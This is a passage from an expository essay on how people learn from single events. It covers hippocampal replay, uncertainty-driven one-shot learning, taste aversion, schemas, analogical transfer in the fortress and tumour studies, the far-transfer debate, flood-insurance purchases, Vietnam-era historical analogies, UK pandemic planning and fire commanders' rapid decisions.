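Researchers have also recorded replay in rats. As a rat moves around, certain neurons in its hippocampus fire in sequence, each at a particular place. During rest, they fire again in the same order, about 20 times faster. Disrupting the bursts of activity that carry replay makes rats worse at turning new experiences into lasting memories. However, some detailed memories of events may depend on the hippocampus for as long as they last, so the transfer may not always be complete.

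Replay may also change how much a single event counts. Kumaran and colleagues propose that the hippocampus replays surprising or emotional events more often than ordinary ones. Their example is a child who knows that dogs are usually friendly and then meets a frightening one. Suppose the child has met 99 friendly dogs and one aggressive dog. If every meeting is replayed once, aggressive dogs make up 1% of what the neocortex learns from. If the frightening meeting is replayed 20 times and the others once each, they make up about 17%. The extra replay might keep the child safe, but 17% is a poor estimate of how many dogs are aggressive.

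### What switches fast learning on

A brain with two learning systems needs a way to select when to use the fast one. To find out how it does this, Lee and colleagues designed their experiment with pictures and money, in which most participants blamed a rare picture for a rare outcome.

Each of the 40 rounds used three new abstract pictures. One appeared 16 times, another eight times and the third once. In the main version, four of the five sequences in a round ended with a gain of $10 and one with a loss of $50. The rare picture and the rare outcome always came in the last two sequences, so that participants already had some experience of the other pictures. Twenty people did this version in a brain scanner. Another 27 did versions with different amounts, which showed that whether the rare outcome was a gain or a loss made no difference and its size mattered only modestly.

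The obvious explanation is that people blame whatever is new for whatever is new. Lee and colleagues propose instead that people learn fastest about the picture whose effects they are most unsure of, compared with the other pictures. Their model keeps two numbers for each picture: how likely it is to be the cause, and how uncertain that estimate is. It then sets a learning rate for each picture, i, from its uncertainty, u:

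learning rate for i = exp(τ × uᵢ) / (the sum of exp(τ × uⱼ) over all the pictures)

The number τ controls how strongly differences in uncertainty affect the learning rates. If all three pictures are equally uncertain, each gets a learning rate of one third. As an invented example, suppose τ is 100, two pictures each have an uncertainty of 0.02, and the third has 0.06. The third then gets a learning rate of about 0.96, so a single outcome can largely determine what the model learns about that picture.

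Novelty and uncertainty usually go together, but the experiment could partly separate them. About 40% of the moments when the model predicted one-shot learning involved familiar pictures. In rounds where the rare picture came with the ordinary outcome, participants tended to blame the familiar pictures for the rare outcome, especially when the model predicted fast learning at some point in the round. The model also predicted people's ratings better than seven other models, with the Rescorla–Wagner model second.

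Lee and colleagues modelled the novelty explanation crudely, which made it easier to beat. When the rare picture came with the ordinary outcome, their novelty model produced random ratings from 0 to 10, so it couldn't have predicted that people would blame the familiar pictures. The Pearce–Hall model, a more serious rival that learns faster when an outcome is surprising, also did worse than the uncertainty model. The results therefore favour uncertainty over novelty, but they don't rule out a better novelty account.

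In the scans, activity in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, on the lower side of the frontal lobe, rose with uncertainty about the cause, even after the researchers had removed the effect of novelty. The hippocampus became more active only when the model's learning rate was in its top tenth, and activity in the two regions was linked at those moments. Lee and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal region may switch the hippocampus on, but they acknowledge that the link is only a correlation. Participants also gave their ratings at the end of each round, so the researchers identified moments of one-shot learning from the model rather than from anything the participants did.

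The experiment also leaves a gap that matters for crises. Watching more sequences generally made the causes clearer, but Lee and colleagues say nobody has yet tested whether one-shot learning still happens in chaotic situations, where uncertainty keeps growing as people see more.

### Taste aversion and changes at the synapse

The oyster dinner may involve a different kind of learning. In the 1950s and 1960s, the psychologist John Garcia and his colleagues showed that rats avoid a taste after a single illness, even one that begins hours after they drank, whereas the longest gap between a picture and an outcome in Lee and colleagues' experiment was about 20 seconds. Garcia and Robert Koelling also gave rats flavoured water while lights flashed and a device clicked. The rats they then made ill avoided the flavour, while those they shocked avoided the lights and clicks. The rats seem to have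 been predisposed to connect illness with food, which is a kind of prior knowledge.

This conditioned taste aversion can also persist despite what a person knows. Someone who catches a stomach virus after eating oysters may find oysters disgusting for years, even while sure that the ones they ate were harmless. Lee and colleagues note that taste aversion may use other brain circuits, and that researchers still disagree about whether it needs the hippocampus. A person can therefore learn from one event without relying on a memory of it, so the fast memory can't explain every case.

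A lasting memory needs a physical trace, and a single event gives the brain little time to make one. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that the connection between two neurons, called a synapse, strengthens when they repeatedly fire together. Laboratory methods for strengthening synapses usually pair the two neurons' activity 75 to 150 times, but a neuron may fire only a few times during a single brief experience.

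*Engrams of Fast Learning* (Piette, Touboul and Venance, 2020) reviews several ways around this problem. In slices of visual cortex, 10 to 15 pairings can be enough. In the hippocampus, dopamine, a chemical the brain releases in response to new or important things, can cut the number needed from 100 to between 5 and 10. Sometimes a single burst of firing is enough. In animals exploring a space, a strong electrical event inside one hippocampal neuron strengthened inputs that arrived up to two or three seconds before or after it, and the neuron then began to respond to a particular place. A window of a few seconds is closer to the timing of real events, in which a cause often comes seconds before its effect.

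Piette and colleagues also describe how one taste-aversion lesson changes the internal structure of neurons in the area of the cortex that handles taste. Synapses running from the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, to the cortex resist further strengthening for at least five days, probably because the lesson has already strengthened them. Much of the evidence about how these changes start comes from brain slices and randomly chosen neurons, so it's uncertain how well it describes the neurons that store a real memory.

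The hippocampus learns faster than the cortex, but some of these findings show that the difference is less sharp than the 1995 theory suggested. After one frightening experience, neurons in the prefrontal cortex join the memory trace immediately, although they need input from the hippocampus and amygdala before the trace works.

### Events stored for no present purpose

When something happens, people often can't tell whether it will matter later. A fast memory that stores the event anyway can help with a goal the learner didn't have at the time. Psychologists call this latent learning.

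In 1929, Hugh Blodgett ran hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group always found food at the end. Another group found none for the first six days and kept making many wrong turns. On the seventh day they found food too, and by the next day they made almost as few errors as the rats that had always found it. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik got a similar result in 1930 with a larger maze, in which one group first found food on the eleventh day.

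The rats had evidently learned something about the maze without a reward, and began to use it once there was food to find. In one trial they learned only where the food was, and they could act on that because they already knew the layout from many earlier runs. Critics replied that leaving the maze each day may have been a small reward, and the unfed rats did improve slightly before they found food. Neither point easily explains such a sudden improvement.

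Replay is a possible mechanism. Kumaran and colleagues report that the hippocampus can replay routes through places an animal has seen but never visited, and join parts of familiar routes into a new shortcut. Researchers have since tried versions of latent learning on neural networks.

A detail that seemed irrelevant when someone noticed it can become useful in a crisis. During an ordinary week, a nurse might notice that one ward's windows open and another's don't. When an airborne infection arrives, that memory helps the nurse decide where to put patients. A nurse who remembered only what served that week's goals would not have this information.

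### New facts that fit, and events that do not

The 1995 theory implied that the neocortex always absorbs a new event slowly. Dorothy Tse, Richard Morris and colleagues challenged this in *Schemas and Memory Consolidation* (2007). They spent weeks teaching rats to match six flavours of food with six places in an arena. This gave the rats a schema, an organised body of knowledge that new facts can fit into. The researchers then paired two new flavours with two new places, for one trial each, and the rats remembered both pairs the next day.

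The new memories became independent of the hippocampus surprisingly quickly. Damage to it three hours after the trial destroyed them, but damage after 48 hours left them intact. In earlier rat experiments, this had taken days or weeks. Rats didn't learn new pairs in one trial when the arena's flavours and places kept changing during training, which prevented them from forming a stable schema.

Kumaran and colleagues accept the finding and revised the theory to allow rapid learning in the neocortex when new information fits what is already stored there. The fit may matter because a network that has learned about robins needs only small changes to handle a sparrow. A penguin contradicts part of what the network has learned about birds, so learning about it quickly does more damage to that earlier learning.

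An event that fits no schema should therefore take longest to become general knowledge. The hippocampus can still record it, but until the slow learning is done, people have to rely on that memory or on written records. They may also lose the unfamiliar parts first. According to McClelland and colleagues, the neocortex has to learn a detail before the memory of it fades from the hippocampus. Details shared with many other events tend to survive, while odd ones tend to disappear unless the brain replays them often enough. For doctors who had dealt with SARS, an earlier disease caused by a related virus, the most important detail to remember about COVID-19 was an odd one, that people without symptoms could spread it.

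The experiment also shows a limit to how far a schema helps. The new pairs had the same form as the old ones, a flavour and a place, so the rats were making a near transfer. An event that only seems to fit a schema, like the hazy X-rays of early 2020, could be worse than one that clearly doesn't fit.

### From a record to a lesson

Even a perfect record of an event doesn't show how far to generalise from it, as with the oyster dinner. The animal's record of meeting the lion includes the place, the water and the time of day, but not which of them matters. Keeping similar events separate makes it harder to tell because, as Kumaran and colleagues point out, separate patterns leave out what the events have in common.

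They propose a partial solution: the hippocampus activates several memories together. If someone has seen a man with a dog, and on another day the same dog with a woman, recalling both events together suggests that the man and woman know each other. This allows some generalisation without slow learning, but it needs at least two events that share something. After a single event, the learner has to use prior knowledge to decide which features matter, so the fast memory can't replace the first view's account of how people choose a lesson.

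The record is also imperfect, because recall starts from part of a pattern and can fill in the rest incorrectly. The day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Jennifer Talarico and David Rubin asked 54 students about how they had heard the news and about a recent ordinary event. They questioned the students again up to 32 weeks later. The two kinds of memory had become inconsistent at about the same rate, but the students remained much more confident in their memories of hearing the news.

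An official who remembers the first week of an epidemic vividly may therefore be wrong about which patient fell ill first, or whether the warning came before or after the decision. The official could then draw a sensible lesson from an inaccurate account of what happened. Notes made at the time are a better guide to the events than the official's confidence in the memory.

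## The view that people carry the structure of an old case to a new one

Even an accurate memory helps only if the person sees that it applies to the new situation. On the third view, people handle an unfamiliar situation by analogy. They find an earlier case whose parts were related in the same way, even if the parts were different. For example, a traffic engineer who once cleared a jammed motorway by holding cars back at the entrances might suggest that an overwhelmed hospital postpone non-urgent admissions. Cars and patients have little in common, but in both cases more are arriving than the system can handle, and delaying some lets the rest get through.

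If people reliably carried the structure of an old case to a new one, one event could prepare them for a crisis that looks nothing like it. Experiments show that people can do this when someone points out the earlier case, but they often fail to notice the connection themselves.

### The fortress and the tumour

Much of the evidence comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Karl Duncker devised. A doctor has a patient with a stomach tumour and can't operate. Strong rays would destroy the tumour, but they would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through. Weak rays would harm neither. How can the doctor use the rays to destroy the tumour and spare the healthy tissue?

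One good answer is to aim several rays at the tumour from different directions at once. Each ray is too weak to damage the tissue it passes through, but their effects add up where they meet. Only 2 of Duncker's 42 participants found this answer, and he had prompted both.

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave people a story with a similar structure. A general wants to capture a dictator's fortress, which has roads running out from it like the spokes of a wheel. He needs his whole army to take it, but the dictator has mined the roads so that small groups can pass safely and a large force would set them off. The general splits his army into small groups and sends each down a different road, so that they all reach the fortress at the same time.

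To use the story on the tumour puzzle, a person has to retrieve it from memory and then align the two situations. The fortress corresponds to the tumour, the army to the rays and the general to the doctor. The person can then infer that because the general divided his army, perhaps the doctor should divide the rays. This takes some adapting, because the puzzle doesn't mention that there are many routes into the body, and people don't naturally think of a ray as something they can divide. Duncker found that more people solved the puzzle when he wrote "particles" instead of "rays".

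The person also has to check the inference, because an analogy can suggest something false. In *Analogy* (2025), an overview of the research, the psychologist Dedre Gentner writes that the parts of the two cases must match up consistently and that the inference must not contradict what the person already knows about the new situation. If the person has a goal, the inference should also help to achieve it.

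Afterwards the person may remember a general rule, or schema, such as "if one strong force would do damage on its way to the target, send several weak ones by different routes". They can apply the rule to a third problem without thinking of fortresses or tumours.

### Which features carry over

Any two situations are alike in some ways and different in others, so a theory of analogy has to explain which features people carry over. Gentner (1983) proposed the best-known answer in *Structure-Mapping*. She distinguishes attributes, which describe one object ("the sun is yellow"), from relations, which connect two or more objects ("the planet revolves around the sun"). Higher-order relations connect other relations, as when one event causes another.

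According to the theory, people drop the attributes, try to keep the relations, and favor relations that belong to a connected system. Gentner calls this last preference systematicity. Her main example is "the hydrogen atom is like the solar system", a comparison that the physicist Ernest Rutherford's model made famous. The nucleus corresponds to the sun, and the electron to a planet.

| The solar system | Kind of feature | The atom |
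|---|---|---|
| The sun is yellow | Attribute | Dropped |
| The sun is hotter than the planet | Isolated relation | Dropped |
| The sun is more massive than the planet | Connected relation | The nucleus is more massive than the electron |
| The sun and the planet are a certain distance apart | Connected relation | The nucleus and the electron are a certain distance apart |
| The sun attracts the planet | Connected relation | The nucleus attracts the electron |
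| The planet revolves around the sun | Connected relation | The electron revolves around the nucleus |
| The attraction causes the planet to revolve | Higher-order relation | The attraction causes the electron to revolve |

"Hotter than" and "more massive than" are the same kind of comparison, but only mass carries over. The reason is in the equation for the force, F, between the sun and the planet:

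F = G × m₁ × m₂ / R² = m₁ × a₁ = m₂ × a₂

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, R is the distance between them, a₁ and a₂ are their accelerations, and G is a constant. Changing one of these quantities affects others. If the planet were more massive than the sun, for example, the sun would revolve around the planet. Temperature doesn't appear in the equation, so knowing that the sun is hotter doesn't help us work out how the planet moves. In the atom, electric charge takes the place of mass in producing the force, but mass still determines how much each object accelerates. Gentner doesn't suppose that people work through the equations. Often they only need to know vaguely that force, mass and motion are related.

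Connected relations are useful because they allow predictions. Gentner also discusses the comparison "heat is like water", which a teacher might use to explain why a warm house cools down in winter. Water flows out of a container that has a hole, so a student could infer that heat escapes through gaps in the house and that the owner should look for them. The container's lid also corresponds to the roof, but that match doesn't explain anything.

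Later experiments have found that people do prefer connected systems, but a connected system can still be the wrong one. For example, the comparison with the solar system also suggests that electrons follow definite paths as planets do, an idea physicists gave up in the 1920s.

Keith Holyoak has a slightly different theory, in which the person's goal determines what matters. In *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, Holyoak and Koh (1987) treat a difference between two cases as harmless if it doesn't affect what would solve the problem. Soldiers and rays are very different, but both can approach from several sides. But if the hospital had only one source of rays, the general's plan would fail there, even though the two situations would look just as similar.

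### Using the story and noticing it

Gick and Holyoak ran five experiments in 1980. The table gives the main results from three of them. Participants given a "hint" were told that an earlier story might help, but not how.

| What participants did before or during the tumour puzzle | Number of people | Share who found the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Read no story | 50 | 8% |
| Read the fortress story, with a hint | 47 | 76% |
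| Read a story about a parade, with a hint | 45 | 49% |
| Memorised the fortress story and two unrelated ones, with a hint | 12 | 92% |
| Memorised the same three stories, without a hint | 15 | 20% |
| Memorised only the fortress story, without a hint | 17 | 41% |
| Received a hint after that attempt | The same 17 | 76% in total |

In the parade story, the general also sends small groups down different roads to the fortress, but he does it so that people all over the country can see the parade. The solution is the same, but the problem is quite unlike the doctor's. The story's middling success rate suggests that people can sometimes copy a solution without matching up the problems, but that doing so is easier when the problems match.

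The most important comparison is between the 92% with a hint and the 20% without one. Both groups had memorised the fortress story shortly before and remembered it about equally well, recalling an average of 32 and 34 of its 43 parts. But 12 of the 15 people without a hint said it hadn't occurred to them to use any of the stories. Most people could apply the story once they knew it was relevant, so the difficulty was in noticing its relevance.

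The groups were small, but other researchers have found the same effect. Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and found that a hint significantly improved people's answers. Novick and Holyoak (1991) described this as the usual result. Holyoak and Koh put the typical rates of solving the puzzle at about 10% without a story, 30% with a story but no hint, and 75% with both. Since 10% would have solved the puzzle anyway, only about one person in five uses the story without a hint.

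It is less clear whether people are more likely to notice an analogy when they already have the problem in mind. In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, 20 people worked on the puzzle for ten minutes, memorised the fortress story and then tried again. Only 35% found the solution on the second attempt without a hint, a similar share to those who had read the story first. But Christensen and Schunn (2005), using other puzzles, found that participants spontaneously used analogous clues they came across after failing to solve a problem.

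People who solve the first problem themselves don't always solve the second one either. Gick and Holyoak gave 45 people the general's problem without its ending, and 22 of them thought of dividing the army. When given a hint to use their earlier ideas, 41% of those 22 solved the tumour puzzle, compared with 76% of the people who had read the general's solution. The 22 had usually proposed several plans, and nobody had told them which one was useful. People who live through a real event are often in the same position, because they try many things at once and don't know which one worked.

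An old case can also limit what people consider. Among people who read no story, 28% suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with only 2% of those who read the fortress story. In a smaller experiment, ten people read a version in which the general digs a tunnel under the mines. Eight suggested operating or putting a tube through the stomach wall, although the puzzle says an operation is impossible. Half of the people without a story suggested this too, so the tunnel story probably strengthened an idea that already appealed to people.

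### What comes to mind first

People are much better at noticing an old case when it looks like the new one. Holyoak and Koh tested 21 students whose psychology textbook explained the tumour puzzle and its solution. Three to seven days after discussing it in class, the students took part in a seemingly unrelated experiment. They had to work out how to repair the filament inside a sealed lightbulb with a laser, without breaking the glass. Without any hint, 17 of the 21 suggested several weak lasers from different directions, compared with one of ten students who had used other textbooks.

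Holyoak and Koh suggest that each feature a new problem shares with a memory makes that memory more active, and that the memory comes to mind once its total activation is high enough. A problem about an X-ray machine, for example, shares more features with a memory about a laser than with one about an army. A case from a different field shares few obvious features with the new problem, so memories that look more similar tend to come to mind instead. Once somebody points out the right case, appearance matters less and shared structure matters more.

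Critics objected that memorising stories for an experimenter is unlike real life. In a study from 2000, Isabelle Blanchette and Kevin Dunbar asked people to invent analogies to support an argument, and they produced far more analogies than people do in memory experiments. But some participants may have made up comparisons to suit the argument rather than remembering them.

Máximo Trench and Ricardo Minervino avoided this problem in 2015 by using popular films that participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. They asked people to argue a point about a new situation by comparing it with something else. 70% of participants used the film when the situation resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when the two shared only an underlying structure. Gentner concludes that people rarely make an analogy spontaneously unless the two cases also look alike. Even 30% may overestimate how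 often people do this in everyday life, since the researchers asked participants to find an analogy.

Relying on appearance is often sensible, though, because things that look alike usually work alike. A nurse who sees a familiar rash and remembers the last patient who had one will usually remember something useful. The hazy X-rays of early 2020 were an exception.

### Why two cases help more than one

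People might notice more easily when a solution applies if they remembered it as a general rule instead of a story about soldiers. In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) tried to get people to form such a rule from a single story. They asked participants to summarise the story, stated its principle for them, or showed them a diagram of it. None of this helped much. People did better after they read two stories and described how the two were alike. One such pair was the fortress story and a story about firefighters throwing water at a blaze from all sides.

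Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, tested whether the benefit came from comparing two stories or just from reading an extra one. Of 19 students who read two stories and compared them, 47% solved the tumour puzzle without a hint. Of another 19 who read both stories but didn't compare them, only 16% did, no better than students who had read a single relevant story. After a hint, the totals were 68% for the first group and 74% for the second. So comparing the stories helped people notice that the stories were relevant, but made no clear difference to whether people could use them.

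The benefit was easily lost. In a second experiment, participants spent about half an hour on a questionnaire for a different study between comparing the stories and trying the puzzle. Only 11% then solved the puzzle without a hint, roughly the rate for people who have never read a story. When the gap was a week and the test was in another room, 7% did. With a hint, the totals rose to 71% and 47%, so many participants had kept the knowledge but hadn't thought to use it.

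Catrambone and Holyoak eventually got people to make the connection on their own after a week, but with a lot of preparation. They used three stories instead of two and asked detailed questions that directed people to the important parts. They also reworded the puzzle slightly to emphasise a feature it shared with the stories, and they already knew the answer when they did this.

Comparing cases also helps people learn outside puzzles. Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003), in *Learning and Transfer*, taught negotiation to beginners and found that those who compared two cases did markedly better than those who studied the same cases separately. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparison the best-established way to help people transfer relations. They also found that comparing two new cases can help people recall an older one with the same structure.

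Comparison, like recalling several memories together, needs at least two events. After a single event, people can look for a second case in the records or in another country, or they can compare the first two incidents of a new crisis as soon as the second happens. A poor comparison can mislead them, because two cases may share a feature that has nothing to do with the cause.

### The dispute over far transfer

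In 1993 the psychologist Douglas Detterman argued that far transfer rarely happens, and that people transfer knowledge only to the extent that two situations are similar. He objected to counting experiments as evidence of transfer when researchers tell participants to use the earlier material, because those participants are following an instruction rather than seeing the connection themselves. He advised teaching people exactly what they need to know instead of hoping they will work it out from something else.

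Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci replied in 2002 that researchers disagreed partly because they had no common definition of "far". They proposed defining it along nine dimensions. Three concern what people transfer: whether it is a fixed procedure or a general principle; whether the test measures speed, accuracy or choice of approach; and how much people have to remember and recognise without help. The other six concern the context. The table applies them to the fortress experiment and to an invented case in which an official who took a course on floods has to deal with a power cut two years later.

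| Dimension | Fortress story to tumour puzzle | Flood course to power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Field of knowledge | War to medicine | Floods to electricity |
| Place | Same room | Classroom to control room |
| Time | Minutes | Two years |
| Purpose | Both are exercises | Exercise to real emergency |
| Social setting | Alone both times | Alone, then in a team |
| Form | Written both times | Reading, then phone calls and screens |

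The experiment required far transfer in only one of the six dimensions, and most people still needed a hint. The official has to make a far transfer in all six. When Catrambone and Holyoak changed only the time, the place and the apparent purpose, transfer without a hint fell to almost nothing. This supports Detterman's view of what people do on their own.

Research on brain training also supports his view. In 2019 Giovanni Sala and colleagues combined the results of earlier meta-analyses of working-memory exercises, video games, music and chess. After correcting for placebo effects and for journals' preference for positive results, they found no far transfer. However, these programmes try to improve general abilities through practice, so their failure is only indirect evidence about whether someone can use the solution to one problem to solve another.

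The best reply to Detterman is that people don't have to notice the connection by themselves. He is right that a hint makes the task easier, but in an organisation a colleague, a checklist or a library of past cases can provide one. The experiments suggest that this could help a great deal, because many people who miss a connection can use it once they are told about it. But Gick and Holyoak's participants had at most three stories to consider and knew that one of them was useful. In a crisis, someone has to choose the case first, and may choose badly.

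Another reply is that experts notice structure more than novices do. In 1981 Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked physicists and students to sort physics problems into groups. The students tended to group problems by the objects in them, such as springs or slopes, while the physicists grouped them by the principle that would solve them, such as conservation of energy. Gentner reports that people get better at retrieving cases by structure alone as they gain expertise in a field, perhaps because its technical terms name common structures. An epidemiologist who knows the term "superspreading" can recognise it in a choir, on a ship or in a meat-packing plant.

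This is good evidence that people can learn to look past surface features, but they seem to learn it within a field. It doesn't show that an epidemiologist would think of an epidemic during a banking crisis.

### When memory holds no close match

On this account, an event with no close match in memory is hard mainly because people will remember the wrong cases. Suppose computers fail in one hospital and then in several others. Technicians will probably think of earlier computer failures, but an outbreak of disease may be a more useful comparison. If a malicious program is spreading between hospitals as a virus spreads between people, cutting the connections between hospitals should slow it.

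The account also predicts that people would find that comparison more easily if they described the problem by its relations ("each failure seems to cause another") instead of its objects ("the computers are down"). It would also help to compare the first two hospitals in detail and to ask people from other fields what the pattern reminds them of. Even a partial match may be useful, as the parade story was.

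The analogy could still be wrong. The hospitals may all have installed the same faulty update at different times. The failures would then resemble food poisoning from a shared supplier, and cutting the connections between hospitals would only make it harder for them to work together. Both comparisons have a connected system of causes and fit what people know on the first day, so the technicians can't use systematicity to choose between them. They need a fact about the new event, such as whether hospitals with no connection to the others are failing too.

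## The view that people often learn the wrong lesson from one event

On the fourth view, people usually settle on one lesson without noticing that they had a choice, unlike the hospital technicians, who know they are choosing between two comparisons. People learn quickly, but the lesson is often too broad, as when a diner gives up all seafood after one bad oyster, or too narrow, as when a town protects only the street that flooded. Sometimes they learn the right lesson but forget it within a few years.

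This view is compatible with most of the experiments behind the other three views. In a typical experiment, researchers chose an example that contained a useful lesson, then tested people on a problem where that lesson applied. Nobody arranges real events this way, so people could do well in the laboratory and still learn the wrong lesson from a disaster.

### Buying insurance after a flood

American flood insurance is a good test of this view because a flood changes little about the decision to buy it. Ordinary home insurance doesn't cover flooding, so homeowners decide each year whether to buy a separate policy. The federal government sets the price, which doesn't rise after a flood. Flood maps are public, and most communities have decades of records. If more people buy insurance after a flood, the most likely reason is that they now think another flood is more probable.

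Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked insurance policies across the country before and after large floods. Compared with the year before the flood, the number of policies per person in flooded communities was 8% higher in the year of the flood and 9% higher a year later. It then fell steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer detect any effect. When the same community flooded again, the number rose and fell in the same way.

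A homeowner who used the full record would hardly have reacted to another flood. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a town has had five floods in 50 years, or 10% a year. A flood the next year makes it six in 51, or about 12%. But a second homeowner, who counts only the last ten years, which included one flood, would go from 10% to 20%, and then down to zero if the next ten years were dry. Gallagher found that people's purchases fit the second homeowner's reasoning more closely.

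The lesson also spread to people it may not have suited. Communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one also bought more insurance, with an increase about a third as large. This increase did not depend on whether the two places had similar flood histories. Purchases also rose by about the same amount after floods that cost little as after expensive ones.

It isn't clear whether people forget the flood or move away and are replaced by newcomers who don't know about it. Purchases fell back faster in growing communities, which suggests that newcomers matter, but counties with many new arrivals did not differ significantly from those with few. The length of time may also matter. Gallagher contrasts the floods with a cluster of cancer cases that all occurred within three years, where an earlier study had found that people's reactions were consistent with using all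 the evidence.

Dropping the insurance isn't always a mistake, since most policies cost 30–40% more than the damage the government expects. Still, Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke cite estimates that more than two thirds of flood-exposed properties in the United States are uninsured.

### Rare events that haven't happened lately

People can also make the opposite mistake of taking too little notice of something rare. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Israel choices between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the odds. The other half could see sample results by pressing two buttons, one for each gamble, as often as they liked before choosing one gamble to play for real money.

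One choice resembled buying insurance. Students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by pressing buttons.

Much of the difference came from small samples. Students typically pressed the buttons about 15 times per choice, or about seven times per gamble. A one-in-ten event has a 48% chance of never appearing in seven presses. Across all the choices, 78% of students saw the rare result less often than its odds implied. In the insurance-like choice, all 12 students who saw the big loss less often than its odds implied took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Students also gave more weight to the results they saw later. The second half of their samples predicted 75% of their choices, and the first half predicted 59%.

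Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that the students may have weighed their evidence correctly but had too little of it. Barron and Ursino replied in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013) that people underweight rare events more than a lack of evidence can explain. If people only lack evidence, showing them the records should be enough, but Gallagher's homeowners had records and maps available and still reacted mainly to the latest flood.

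People who rely on a few recent cases, as the fast learner did in the oyster example, can overreact to a recent flood or ignore the risk of one when none has come for years. Officials can also have few cases to rely on. If a disaster has a 5% chance of happening each year, an official who has been in the job for ten years has about a 60% chance of never having dealt with one in that time.

### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

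Political leaders often have only a few past cases to learn from, some of them famous. *Analogies at War* (Khong, 1992) examines how American officials used three such cases in 1965, when President Lyndon Johnson decided to send a large ground force to Vietnam. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France had let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. In Korea, American-led forces had pushed back an invasion from the Communist north in 1950, but China entered the war when those forces approached its border. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese forces had defeated the French.

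Khong used interviews and declassified documents to argue that historical comparisons shaped leaders' decisions and were not only used to defend them afterward. A leader can use a past case to decide what kind of situation this is, what is at stake, what to do, whether it will work, whether it is right and what could go wrong. Comparing Vietnam to Korea suggested that North Vietnam was an outside aggressor and that American troops could stop it, but also that attacking too hard would bring in China. Johnson sent troops and expanded the bombing gradually instead of launching an all-out attack on the north. The comparison helps explain why he chose this option over harsher ones, which is stronger evidence of its influence than a list of speeches that mention Korea.

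But *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (American Diplomacy, 2011) argues that the war in Vietnam had local roots, whereas the major Communist powers directed the one in Korea. The article also argues that the officials had understood Korea correctly. If so, they learned an accurate lesson from one war and then applied it to a different kind of war.

Some officials saw the problem. George Ball, the under secretary of state, listed the differences between Vietnam and Korea and warned that the United States could end up like France. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, answered with a memo on how the American position differed from France's. Both men could find the flaws in a comparison they disliked, but they had more trouble agreeing on which comparison to use. The Korean War was recent and American, and Korea, like Vietnam, was a divided Asian country with a Communist north.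 Laboratory studies also find that people tend to remember cases that look like the new one.

The lesson of one war can also replace the lesson of another. The defence analyst Jeffrey Record describes Munich and Vietnam as perhaps the two most influential comparisons in American foreign policy. People usually cite Munich to argue for using force early and Vietnam to argue for staying out, so a leader can find a famous precedent for either choice.

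This evidence is biased, because scholars write more about disasters than about comparisons that worked. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Ball and Robert Kennedy objected that a surprise air strike on Cuba would be like the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. The comparison was one reason the president's advisers moved towards a naval blockade, and the crisis ended without a war.

### Preparing for influenza

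A government can also write a lesson into a plan and keep it for years. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK's public inquiry into COVID-19, concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The only national pandemic strategy was for influenza. The health department published the strategy in 2011, after a review of the response to swine flu in 2009 and 2010, and never updated it.

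Officials planned for an outbreak in which half the population would fall ill and 2.5% of those would die. In 2020, that would have meant up to 837,500 deaths. They were almost certain that nobody could contain a new virus, so they planned more to cope with the deaths than to prevent them. This assumption is easier to defend for influenza than for early COVID-19. Influenza usually passes from one person to the next in about three days, while early COVID-19 took around five, which left more time to trace contacts.

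The strategy was supposed to be adaptable, and the officials' slogan was "ready for flu, ready for anything". Britain also had a separate programme for rare and dangerous infections, with testing, contact tracing and isolation, but nobody had prepared to do these things for a whole country. Neither the strategy nor the programme was suited to COVID-19. The government abandoned the strategy and improvised a lockdown. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, told the inquiry that assuming the virus would inevitably spread was a bigger mistake than planning for the wrong virus.

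Swine flu was only one reason for the mistake. Influenza had also caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968, so preparing for it again was reasonable. The inquiry also had the benefit of hindsight, and a Treasury official told it that no department could write detailed plans for every possible emergency. But Hallett criticises officials for considering only one type of pandemic and not working out which responses would suit milder or deadlier pandemics, rather than for failing to predict a coronavirus.

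South Korea did better, learning something useful from a single outbreak. In 2015 it had 186 cases of MERS, another disease caused by a coronavirus. It then changed its rules so that laboratories could use new tests in an emergency before full approval, and it authorised a COVID-19 test in early February 2020. This was a near transfer, and the country was lucky that the next virus was similar.

### How fire commanders decide

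The best evidence against the sceptical view comes from people who make urgent decisions for a living. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 firefighters, averaging 23 years' experience, about a difficult and unusual incident each had commanded. The researchers identified 156 points at which a commander could have acted differently. They found signs that the commander had compared options side by side at fewer than 12% of these points. At over 80%, the commander recognised the situation as a familiar type and knew what to do. According to a USDA Forest Service account of the research, about 80% of the decisions took less than a minute.

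Klein and colleagues called their explanation the recognition-primed decision model. Suppose a commander arrives at an apartment block with flames coming from a second-floor window, and recognises a typical apartment fire. According to Firehouse's *"Natural" Decision Making for Incident Commanders*, this recognition gives the commander realistic goals, the signs that matter, an expectation of what should happen next and the usual course of action, which here might be to take a hose up the stairs.

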